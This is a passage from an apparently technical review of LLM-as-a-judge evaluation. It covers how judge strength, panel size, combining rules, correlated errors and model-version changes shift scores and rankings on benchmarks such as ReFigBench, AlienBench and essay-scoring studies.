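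Qwen may also have overlooked the missing connectors. When Fan and colleagues removed editability from the rubric and recalculated GPT-5.4's totals, the effects became +3.3 for MiniMax-M3 and +0.1 for MiMo-v2.5, close to Qwen's figures. But the loss for Claude Opus 4.6 also disappeared, whereas Qwen's scores still showed a loss of 2.2 points, so overlooked connectors can explain only part of the pattern. Comparing the two judges' scores on each part of the rubric would show where the rest comes from.

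A rescore with a weak judge should recalculate each finding that the evaluation claims, as well as the overall ranking. Here GPT-5.5 easily kept its lead, but two of the five workflow results depended on the judge.

### When the judge's strength matters little

Some results hardly change across a wide range of judges. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of people's taste in creative and technical work can be put into words. They had a judge score each text on many written criteria, then trained a model to combine those scores and predict a human decision, such as which answer the asker of a mathematics question accepted. A second trained model also reads the text itself, and if it predicts better than the first, the criteria have left something out.

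Spangher and colleagues repeated the scoring with seven judges, the weakest being Mistral-7B, to check whether the criteria were fine but the judge was too weak to apply them. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a text people preferred above one they passed over, where 0.5 is chance. AUC varied across the judges by 0.023 on a mathematics task and by 0.031 on a task using answers from Stack Overflow, a programming site.

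The main result is a ratio, which makes it more sensitive to the judge than those small numbers suggest. It is the share of the second model's above-chance performance that the criteria can match:

$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

For votes on short stories, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, which gives a share of 57%. Lowering the first by 0.031 would reduce the share to 46%. In the sweep, changing the judge typically moved the shares by 4 to 7 points, and by at most about 10 with the 7-billion-parameter model. The order of the tasks stayed the same.

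This supports the claim that weak judging doesn't account for the missing part of people's preferences. It is much weaker evidence about using a 7-billion-parameter model to give final grades, because a raw score from a single weak judge doesn't pass through a trained model. That model can learn to correct for a lenient judge, and it combines many criteria, so errors on any one of them matter less.

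### Strength, number and family change together

Rescoring with a single weak judge instead of a strong panel changes the number of judges and often the model family, as well as the judges' strength. Any of these changes could contribute to a disagreement between the two scores.

The number of judges can matter a great deal by itself. Suppose that real differences in quality between artifacts have a variance of 1, and that each judge adds independent error, also with a variance of 1. Averaging three judges cuts the error variance to one third. Two such panels would correlate at 0.75. A panel and one additional judge *of the same strength* would correlate at only

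$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\tfrac13)(1+1)}} \approx 0.61.$$

A single strong judge would have agreed with the strong panel no better than the weak judge did, so an evaluator who saw the weak judge's 0.61 might wrongly blame the weak model. Vossler and colleagues also found that averaging their two weak judges, instead of relying on one, raised the correlation with the true GPQA ranking from 0.87 to 0.92.

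ReFigBench avoids this problem by comparing one judge with one judge. But its two judges differ in family and settings as well as strength. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort, while Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. A few extra scorings would help separate the possible causes.

| Extra scoring | Compare it with | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Each panel member's score by itself | The panel's average | Number of judges |
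| A smaller model from a panel member's family | That panel member | Strength |
| A strong model from the weak judge's family | The weak judge | Strength |
| The same strong model | One panel member of similar measured accuracy | Family |
| Several weak models from different families, averaged | Each weak model by itself | Number of judges |
| The weak judge again, with the same settings | Its first run | Chance variation |

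The panel members' separate scores are the best place to start, because they show how far a single strong judge's scores differ from the panel's. If the evaluator has stored them, they require no new scoring. The other scorings can use a random sample of the artifacts, as long as it is large enough to detect the difference in question. Where human labels exist, "strength" in these comparisons should mean measured accuracy on similar work.

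## How a panel of strong judges forms a score

To get one score from a panel, the evaluator chooses the judges, runs them separately on the same artifact and combines their verdicts using a rule. Each choice can change the score. How much a panel improves on a single judge depends mostly on whether its members make different mistakes.

### Choosing the members

Evaluators usually choose judges from different developers, partly because a model may favour work from its own family. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to score descriptions of alien creatures written by ten models, four of which came from the judges' developers. Averaging the three scores reduces any such favouritism but does not remove it. If one judge adds 6 points to its own family's work, the average for that work rises by 2.

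A stricter evaluation uses judges that are not among the systems being tested. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-Plus to grade answers in *WILDTRACE*, a benchmark of questions about long documents, and describe these judges as "non-contestant". None of the three was among the 18 systems tested, but eight of those systems, including the top two, were other Claude, Qwen or Gemini models. This doesn't show that the ranking is biased, but excluding the judges' entire model families would be a much stronger safeguard than excluding only the judges themselves.

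The strictest rule is that no judge scores work from its own family, but this can skew the results when some judges are more severe than others. Suppose judge A gives every system 6 points more than judges B and C do. If all three judges score everything, every system gains 2 points and the comparison stays fair. If each judge skips its own family, a system from A's developer gains nothing, while systems from B's and C's developers gain 3 points. Equally good systems then end up 3 points apart, although no judge favoured any of them. The evaluator has to correct for severity before averaging, or find judges from families that aren't being evaluated.

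### Scoring separately

Panel members normally receive the same prompt and no verdicts from each other, so one judge's mistake can't influence the others. They can still make the same mistake independently. The WILDTRACE judges received the question, the rubric and the answer, but not the source document. If an answer contains a false claim that the rubric doesn't mention, all three judges are likely to miss it.

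Some evaluators have judges debate instead. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges exchange up to three rounds of rebuttals about which of two answers was better. Pairs of unequal strength changed their verdicts most. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% accuracy after debating, 24 points higher than in the first round, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself. Debate may have raised the pair to its stronger member's level, but it did not raise it any higher. Even the gain is uncertain, because the software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and did not record how often this happened.

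### One set of verdicts, several results

Suppose three judges give a report 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and the pass mark is 7.

| Combining rule | Result | Does the report pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | No |
| Median (the middle score) | 7 | Yes |
| Majority of pass/fail votes | 2 of 3 pass it | Yes |
| Unanimity | 2 of 3 pass it | No |

The right result depends on why the third judge gave a 3. If it detected a fabricated experiment that the others missed, the median discards the best-informed score. If it misread the rubric, using the mean lets one error fail a good report. Evaluators should choose the rule before seeing the scores, because otherwise they can often pick whichever rule gives the result they prefer. With an odd number of judges, the median meets the pass mark exactly when a majority of the scores do.

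When judges' errors are purely random, the mean of their scores is a better estimate than the median. If the errors are normally distributed, the median of three scores has about 35% more variance than their mean, so the median of three judges' scores is about as precise as the mean of 2.2 judges' scores.

The median is more useful when a judge fails outright. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, ran 13 openly available models as judges and found that the parser could not read 0.6% of verdicts on one dataset and 3.4% on another. For the smallest judge, with four billion parameters, the failure rate reached 33%. Their pipeline scored each unreadable verdict as zero. If the three judges give 8, 7 and an accidental 0, the mean drops to 5 but the median stays at 7.

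Acharya and colleagues write the average error that such failures add to the mean as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,(f_i - y),$$

where $k$ is the number of judges, $a_i$ is how often judge $i$ fails, $f_i$ is the average score it gives when it does, and $y$ is the score the artifact deserves. They prove that this bias has no upper limit, however many judges there are. That sounds alarming, but the proof needs failed scores that can lie arbitrarily far outside the scale. If a report deserves a 7 and one of three judges returns a zero 3.4% of the time, the mean falls by only 0.08 points on average. At a failure rate of 33%, it falls by 0.77. A panel of strong judges that rarely produce unreadable verdicts has little to fear here, particularly if the evaluator retries failed calls.

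For rubrics with several aspects, Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the set of aspect scores with the smallest total distance from all the judges' sets. It gives less weight to a judge whose scores look reasonable individually but form an unusual combination. When they added failures of this kind to the data, at rates of up to 50%, the geometric median lowered error by about 19%. In a three-judge panel, it can withstand one broken judge but not two. When they added only ordinary random error, the mean did best.

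### When every judge must agree

Requiring unanimity makes sense when accepting bad work does much more harm than rejecting good work. Three judges like the one in the earlier example, which accepts 95% of good work and 30% of bad work, would behave as follows if their errors were independent.

| Rule | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Majority of three | 99.3% | 21.6% |
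| All three must accept | 85.7% | 2.7% |

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tried unanimous voting on database code. Six open models wrote queries for 82 requests, and the same six models judged all 492 queries. Ullah and Serwadda checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten databases and comparing the results with those of a human-written query. They then tested every possible committee of one to six judges.

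The best pairs and trios of judges accepted nearly all the correct queries, but also somewhat under 60% of the wrong ones. Three independent judges who each accepted 60% of wrong queries would all accept a given wrong query only 22% of the time, so these judges probably wrongly accepted many of the same queries. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. These rates are rough because five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, so there were few wrong queries to judge.

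The membership of a committee mattered as well as its size. Committees that included the two strongest models were often near the top, and those with weaker models were more often near the bottom. This is expected when judges must be unanimous, since a single poor judge can veto good work.

### What a majority gains

Suppose each judge gives the right yes/no verdict with probability $p = 0.8$, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

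$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

So three judges who are each right 80% of the time would be right 89.6% of the time together. Five would reach 94.2% and nine would reach 98.0%. (Voting helps only if judges are right more than half the time. Below that, a larger panel is more reliably wrong.)

Real judges tend to trip over the same artifacts. Yang and colleagues describe this with a *beta-binomial model*, in which every artifact has its own probability $q$ of getting the right verdict from a judge. For an easy artifact $q$ is close to 1, and for a misleading one it may be close to 0. Across artifacts, $q$ follows a beta distribution with parameters

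$$\alpha = ps, \qquad \beta = (1-p)s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1,$$

where $\rho$ is the error correlation. For a given artifact the judges still vote independently. Their errors are correlated because they all face the same easy and difficult artifacts.

With $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, two judges are both right with probability

$$E[q^2] = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.64 + 0.096 = 0.736,$$

and all three are right with probability $E[q^3] \approx 0.699$. The majority is therefore right with probability

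$$3E[q^2] - 2E[q^3] \approx 2.208 - 1.398 = 0.81.$$

The expected gain from adding two judges shrinks from 9.6 points to 1 point. Adding more judges after that hardly helps, as the table shows for judges who are each right 80% of the time.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 0.3 | 83.6% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

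### Effective votes

There is a similar result for averages. If $k$ judges' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr).$$

An average of $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

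At a correlation of 0.6, three judges are equivalent to $3/2.2 \approx 1.36$ independent ones, and nine are equivalent to $9/5.8 \approx 1.55$. Adding more judges can't raise this number above $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so the limit here is 1.67. At a correlation of 0.3, three judges are equivalent to 1.88 independent ones and nine to 2.65, with a limit of 3.33. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between their judges and chose panels of three for this reason.

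Shared errors also make a panel agree more closely with a rescore while making the panel less accurate, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In the earlier example, artifact quality and each judge's independent error both had a variance of 1, and a panel of three correlated at 0.61 with a fourth judge of equal strength. If all four judges' errors correlate at 0.6, that figure rises to 0.86, but the panel's correlation with true quality falls from 0.87 to 0.76.

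### How correlated judges' errors are in practice

Yang and colleagues had one model vote several times on the same items, with its settings adjusted so that its answers varied. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers chosen to be hard to judge, the errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model about 1.3 to 1.4.

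The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of eight items. This is weak evidence for or against voting, though, because the model chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. Five independent votes, each with 46.3% accuracy, would have lowered the result to about 43%.

Across all the repeated-vote panels, predictions that assumed independent errors missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs. The beta-binomial predictions missed by 0.8 and 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlations from the same votes, so these small errors show that the beta-binomial model describes the panels well, but they are weaker evidence that it could predict the accuracy of a new panel.

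Panels that mixed model families did worse than they would have if their judges' errors had been independent. So did repeated votes from a single model, which would be expected to share errors. The mixed panels may have shared errors partly because Yang and colleagues gave all the judges the same prompt.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a much more varied panel of 32 models, which labelled 1,000 items from each of three language tasks. In two of the tasks, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item already had labels from 100 people.

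Li and colleagues marked each verdict as right or wrong against the most common human label. On this measure, the 32 judges provided 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three tasks, which corresponds to an average error correlation of roughly 0.43 to 0.49 in the formula above. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Kohli in which nine judges provided about two effective votes.

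Counting labels only as right or wrong leaves out how people disagree. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a judge that picks the second label makes the same binary error as one that picks the third, although the second is far more defensible. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. They then asked how many randomly chosen human labels per item would produce the same squared error. By this measure, which they call distributional error, the panel was equivalent to 2.30, 3.75 and 3.44 people. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would raise these figures by an estimated 0.04 to 0.12.

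These were classification tasks with two or three labels, and the judges returned only a label. The figures may not carry over to long artifacts such as research reports. A report can go wrong in many more ways, so judges might notice different faults and make less correlated errors. But they might also all be impressed by the same confident prose, which would make their errors more correlated.

### Strong members can be redundant

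Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five or seven judges from their 32 models on the three language tasks. They did the same with a partly different group of judges on a set of comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight combinations of task and panel size, some other panel had both a more accurate majority vote and more varied errors than the panel of the most accurate individual judges.

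Replacing at most two members was enough to improve both. The added models ranked 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy, and the removed models ranked 1st to 6th. The removed models had made much the same mistakes as the strong models that stayed.

The accuracy gains were small, between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points when Li and colleagues chose the swap that most increased the variety of errors. Part of the gain may be luck, because they selected and evaluated the panels on the same items. Even so, a weaker judge can be worth adding to a panel if it errs on different artifacts. This depends on the combining rule, because a majority vote can overrule the weaker judge's mistakes, while a unanimity rule turns them into vetoes, as it did for Ullah and Serwadda.

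### Can a panel of small models beat one large judge?

Later work usually cites *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) as the argument for panels. The paper compares GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. For questions with right or wrong answers, it uses "max voting", which seems to mean taking the verdict with the most votes. For scores from 1 to 5, it uses the mean, because three judges often produced no majority.

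The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all three question-answering datasets for which Verga and colleagues report Cohen's kappa. The last column shows the result for the panel's best single member.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Panel | Best panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.763 | 0.749 (Haiku) |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.906 | 0.902 (Command R) |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.873 (Haiku) |

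Most of the panel's lead over GPT-4 can't have come from voting, because Haiku alone beat GPT-4 on all three datasets. The panel was at most 0.014 ahead of its best member and fell slightly behind it on HotpotQA. That fits the later evidence that judges share many errors. The panel still helps an evaluator who doesn't know in advance which small model is best, since it came first or second every time.

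GPT-4 also had trouble with the task itself, which was only to check whether a response matched a reference answer. Verga and colleagues suspect that it brought in too much outside knowledge. When they added an instruction not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed more than two thirds of the panel's lead.

The panel's ranking of chat models agreed more closely with the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard than any of its members' rankings did. Its Kendall's tau with the leaderboard was 0.778, against 0.730 for its best member and 0.667 for GPT-4. The panel also reduced judges' favouritism towards themselves and related models. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although the leaderboard placed it fourth. On one of the question-answering datasets, each model that was also a judge got its most favourable score from itself. Across models,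 the panel's deviations from human scoring had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge.

The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 at the prices of the time. Verga and colleagues had good evidence that three cheap judges could replace one expensive judge on these tasks, but they acknowledged that they did not test mathematics or reasoning. Their result gives little reason to expect three small models to catch a subtle flaw in a long report if none of them can spot it alone.

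### Removing one judge

Evaluators often check a panel by removing one judge at a time and recomputing the results. They can compare the remaining judges' average with the full panel's average or, for a more demanding test, with the removed judge's scores. With the same variances as before and independent errors, the average of three judges correlates at 0.94 with the average of any two of them, mostly because the two averages share scores. The third judge's scores correlate with the other two judges' average at only 0.58.

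Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen used the demanding version on AlienBench. Each judge decided whether ten features of a creature, such as its symmetry or way of moving, departed from what is typical on Earth, and the score was the number of departures. Each judge's ranking of the ten models correlated with the other two judges' ranking at 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.99 for GPT-5.4. The researchers write in their main text that all three judges met the threshold of 0.9 set in advance, but the results in their appendix put Claude just below it.

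They also removed each judge from the panel in turn, and no model from that judge's family dropped in the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from fifth to fourth without the Claude judge, although the main text states that all four models kept their ranks. This is some evidence against strong favouritism, but a judge could favour its family by a few tenths of a point without changing any rank. Judges can also agree more easily on this task than on most open-ended work, because the rubric spells out what counts. For example, a creature with six legs gets no point for movement because it still walks on legs.

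In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) removed judges from a panel of Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. The panel used the judges' median rating to set the difficulty of 378 player actions in an exercise resembling a wargame, and a fixed die roll then decided whether each action succeeded. Removing one judge changed 3.8% of outcomes on average, and no judge had much more influence than the others. When there was only one judge, switching from Opus 5 to Gemini changed 7.9% of outcomes.

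The comparison that makes the panel look about twice as stable is uneven, as Epstein acknowledges. The 7.9% comes from judges who adjusted a difficulty set by a rulebook, whereas the panel's judges set the difficulty themselves. When a single judge set the difficulty, replacing that judge changed 17.5% of outcomes, and running the same judge again changed 13.5% to 15.9%. The 3.8% includes none of this variation between runs, because removing a panel member reuses the stored verdicts. Removing one judge of four is also a smaller change than replacing the only one. Epstein suggests replacing one panel member with a fifth judge as a fairer test, but has not run it.

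The spread between the most and least generous judge had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's, although Epstein had expected the panel to disagree most on the least secure rulings. The judges could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The experiment had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show whether the panel ruled better than a single judge. Removing judges one at a time also can't expose a mistake that all of them make, because the remaining judges will still make it.

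## How a change of judge moves scores and rankings

Removing one judge from a panel changes only part of each score. Rescoring with a weak model replaces the whole panel, and the new scores can differ from the old ones in several ways at once. They may all be higher, rank the artifacts differently, or be so close together that the ranking means little. An evaluator needs to know which change has happened, because subtracting a few points corrects only a uniform increase.

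### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate these changes by writing a judge as a formula:

$$s_v(x) = g_v\bigl(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the artifact and $s_v(x)$ is the score that judge $v$ gives it. The list $z(x)$ contains the artifact's assessment on each criterion, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights $w_v$ set how much each criterion counts, so $w_v^{\top} z(x)$ is a weighted sum. The offset $b_v$ raises or lowers this sum by the same amount for every artifact. The function $g_v$ converts the resulting total into a score, and a higher total always gives a higher score before rounding.

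Changing $b$ moves the origin of the scale, while changing the relative weights in $w$ can change the order of the artifacts. If $g$ becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution because very different totals produce almost the same score.

Suppose the old judge weights soundness and novelty equally, with no offset, and scores four research proposals. The table compares it with three replacements. The last column uses the old weights but converts each total $u$ to $7 + 0.1(u-5)$, rounded to a whole number.

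| Proposal (soundness, novelty) | Old judge | Offset raised by 1 | Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | Flattened scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 4) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 7 |
| B (5, 6) | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 7 |
| C (3, 4) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 7 |
| D (4, 8) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7 |

Raising the offset doesn't change the order of the proposals, but with a pass mark of 6, proposal B now passes. Subtracting a point from each score undoes the change. With the new weights, A falls behind B, and no conversion from old scores to new ones can reproduce this. A and D both scored 6.0 with the old judge, so any conversion would give them the same new score, but they now score 5.2 and 6.8. The flattened scale no longer separates the proposals, so no conversion can recover their differences. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend recalibrating after a change of origin, rescoring the work (or keeping the old judge) after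 a change of order, and not using a judge that has lost its resolution.

They also prove the general version of the argument about A and D. If the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, a single increasing function converts every old score into the new one. If they aren't, and the artifacts are varied enough, some pairs must swap places. For example, suppose two artifacts tie under the old weights but not under the new ones. A tiny improvement to the one the new judge ranks lower will make the old judge rank it higher, while the new judge still ranks it lower.

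### Three changes of version

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer version from the same family. Both versions in each pair scored the same research proposals with the same prompt. The proposals came from machine-learning conference submissions, and human reviewers had already assessed their soundness. Zhang and Yang decided on their main analyses before each stage of the scoring.

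They checked judges on a fixed set of 48 proposals, the *anchors*, of which 12 were clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. They also scored a larger pool, chosen without regard to flaws, which had 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Kendall's tau on pool | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
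| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Changing the Qwen version comes closest to shifting every score by the same amount. The shift is about the same on both sets of proposals, and it is lenient for weak, middling and strong proposals alike. The ranking also changed, but much of that change is chance variation. When each Qwen version scored the pool a second time, its two rankings had a tau of only 0.68 to 0.70, and 24% to 29% of the top 30% changed. Swapping the version therefore replaced about 12 percentage points more of the top group than running the same version again.

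Gemma is the clearest case of a new version ranking proposals in a different order. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest. Despite these differences, the average shift on the pool was small, with a 95% interval from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. A constant offset can't produce this pattern. A steeper scale could, since it would push weak proposals down and strong ones up, but when Zhang and Yang converted the scores with a straight line, the SD of the differences between the two versions' scores fell only from 1.33 to 1.29 points. Chance doesn't explain these differences either, because they were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81 between repeated measurements.

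Mistral-Small 3.2 could no longer separate most proposals, giving 93% of the pool the same score. At most 7% can have scored higher, so at least three quarters of the new top 30% were chosen by whatever rule broke the ties. This makes the 59% turnover hard to interpret. A random draw would have replaced about 70% of the group, and a later analysis in the same paper implies a turnover of only about 34% for Mistral. The old version was also unreliable, changing 38% of its own top group when it scored the pool again. The concentration of scores is much stronger evidence that the new version failed to separate proposals than the exact turnover is.

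The new Mistral model still produced readable verdicts and different written reasons for each proposal. When the prompt asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones. However, it failed to turn these observations into a useful number. Changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made little difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced the share of anchors given the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. On 48 pieces of Python code, the same model used its scale normally, with 31% of the scores on one value. A judge can therefore be useless for one task and prompt and still work for another.

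### Why the same facts did not close the gap

The gap between the two judges might arise because the newer model has more information about a proposal's subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang had a model from another family extract basic facts from each proposal and gave the same list to both judges. As a placebo, they also tried a list of general statements about the research field, with nothing specific to the proposal. If missing information caused the gap, the real facts should have narrowed it much more than the placebo did.

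| What both versions received | Qwen 3.6 compared with 3.5 | Gemma 4 compared with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal alone | 0.32 SD more lenient | 0.26 SD stricter |
| The proposal and facts from it | 0.24 SD more lenient | 0.23 SD stricter |
| The proposal and general statements | 0.15 SD more lenient | 0.15 SD stricter |

The placebo narrowed both gaps at least as much as the facts did. Zhang and Yang conclude that the small effect came from the extra block of text rather than its content. Both judges already had the proposal. In terms of the formula, a list of facts from it did not make them weight the criteria or use the scale in the same way.

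This is limited evidence, because the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found, by a rough word-matching measure. Coverage was low because Zhang and Yang deliberately removed anything evaluative. Two judges with the same facts can still differ in whether they notice a missing control group. Lists of actual flaws covered about 29% of the flaws reviewers had found and had mixed results. On flawed proposals, these lists narrowed the gap between the Qwen versions by about 0.33 SD and between the Gemma versions by 0.05 SD, but a planned repeat with Mistral found no benefit.

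The judges' written reasons also suggest that the versions assessed the proposals differently. Another model compared the reasons wherever a score had moved by at least one point. It found that both versions gave substantively the same reasons in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the newer version cited different flaws. Nobody checked these comparisons against human readers, but if they are roughly right, the criterion assessments $z(x)$ change along with the weights, and the formula is too simple.

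The Qwen versions also responded differently to false information. When Zhang and Yang gave them a clean proposal with a list of flaws from a different proposal, Qwen 3.5 lowered its score by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 by 0.30.

### Are weaker judges more lenient?

Several comparisons suggest that weaker judges give higher scores. On ReFigBench, Qwen3.6-27B scored every configuration higher than GPT-5.4 did. A weak judge gives higher scores when it misses faults, but it can also miss merits and give lower ones, as the earlier yes/no example showed.

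The most direct support for the rule comes from *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks based on requests that employees of an AI start-up had made to an AI agent. On 120 of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the work of 32 combinations of model and harness, and other judges then rescored the same work. Stronger judges generally gave lower scores than less capable ones, so Zhong and colleagues advise against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard.

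The ranking was more stable than the scores. Capable judges kept strong systems in the upper tier and weak systems in the lower one. On individual outputs, the rank correlation between GPT-5.4's scores and Sonnet's was 0.918 for text and 0.866 for visual work. The middle of the ranking moved most, especially for visual work. This may be because many systems there have similar scores, so a slight change in how a judge weights the criteria can swap them. A rescore that puts the 14th system above the 17th is therefore weak evidence that it is better, even if the rescore reliably separates the best systems from the worst.

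A conservative judge wasn't always right. Zhong and colleagues had people rate 48 outputs, half text and half visual, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the text outputs, the human average was 0.476 and Sonnet's was 0.504, with a rank correlation of 0.790. On the visual outputs, the human average was 0.666 and Sonnet's was 0.492, with a rank correlation of −0.259. With so few outputs, the negative correlation could easily be chance, but nothing here suggests that Sonnet's lower visual scores came from better judgment.

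*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Compared with the human scores, Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points more generous on the 1,000-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points harsher. Despite this 219-point span, all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection.

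Sunkavalli groups the judges by price, a rough stand-in for general capability. The table shows each group's average severity, which is how far its judges scored below people, as a percentage of the scale.

| Price group | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap (6 judges) | 6.2% | 20.2% |
| Middle (4 judges, 3 for English) | 10.2% | 18.9% |
| Premium (2 judges) | 13.7% | 17.5% |

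On the Portuguese essays, more expensive judges were harsher on average, as the rule predicts, but on the English essays they were slightly more lenient. Some individual judges also didn't fit the rule. The cheap Amazon Nova Lite was the second-harshest judge of the Portuguese essays, and the cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest judge of the English ones. The exact wording of the prompt may explain part of this. When Sunkavalli reworded it, the judges' order of severity barely changed in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

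Newer versions of a judge model don't all shift scores in the same direction either. The table also includes five version changes from Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays and two that Zhang and Yang tested on research proposals through the developers' online services.

| Change of judge | Shift |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points stricter |
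| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points stricter |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points stricter |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.73 SD stricter |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | 0.42 SD more lenient |

Including the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral pairs, five changes were towards leniency and five towards strictness, although Gemma's direction is uncertain. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge, so most of these pairs test recency more than strength. The DeepSeek pair is a better test of strength, because Flash and Pro belong to the same generation and Pro is the more capable tier. Pro was more lenient by a clear margin on the 48 anchors. The effect of a change can also depend on the work being judged. The two Qwen versions were almost equally severe on the Python code, despite the clear shift on proposals.

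Strong judges also differ from one another. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models with native-speaker experts who had graded 302 answers. On average, GPT-5.4 gave scores 1.1 percentage points lower than the experts did. The other four gave higher scores than the experts, Grok 4.3 by 2.0 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.3, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.1 and Qwen Plus by 6.6. Small differences between these figures may not mean much, because no judge scored its own developer's models and Gemini and Grok therefore graded fewer answers.

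Four of the five judges look lenient in the Arabic benchmark, whereas 11 of Sunkavalli's 12 judges look harsh. The rubrics may explain much of this difference. In the Arabic benchmark, the experts wrote a penalty only after finding that error in the answer. A judge could agree with the penalty or miss it but couldn't add others, so every disagreement over penalties raised the judge's score. Only the criteria that award points could make a judge harsher than the experts.

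These results suggest that "weaker means more lenient" is a reasonable first guess for some rubrics but a poor general rule. If a weak judge scores a set of reports 8 points above a strong panel, the panel may have caught faults that the weak judge missed. But two strong judges could also differ by that much. In the English essays, the difference between the most and least severe judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

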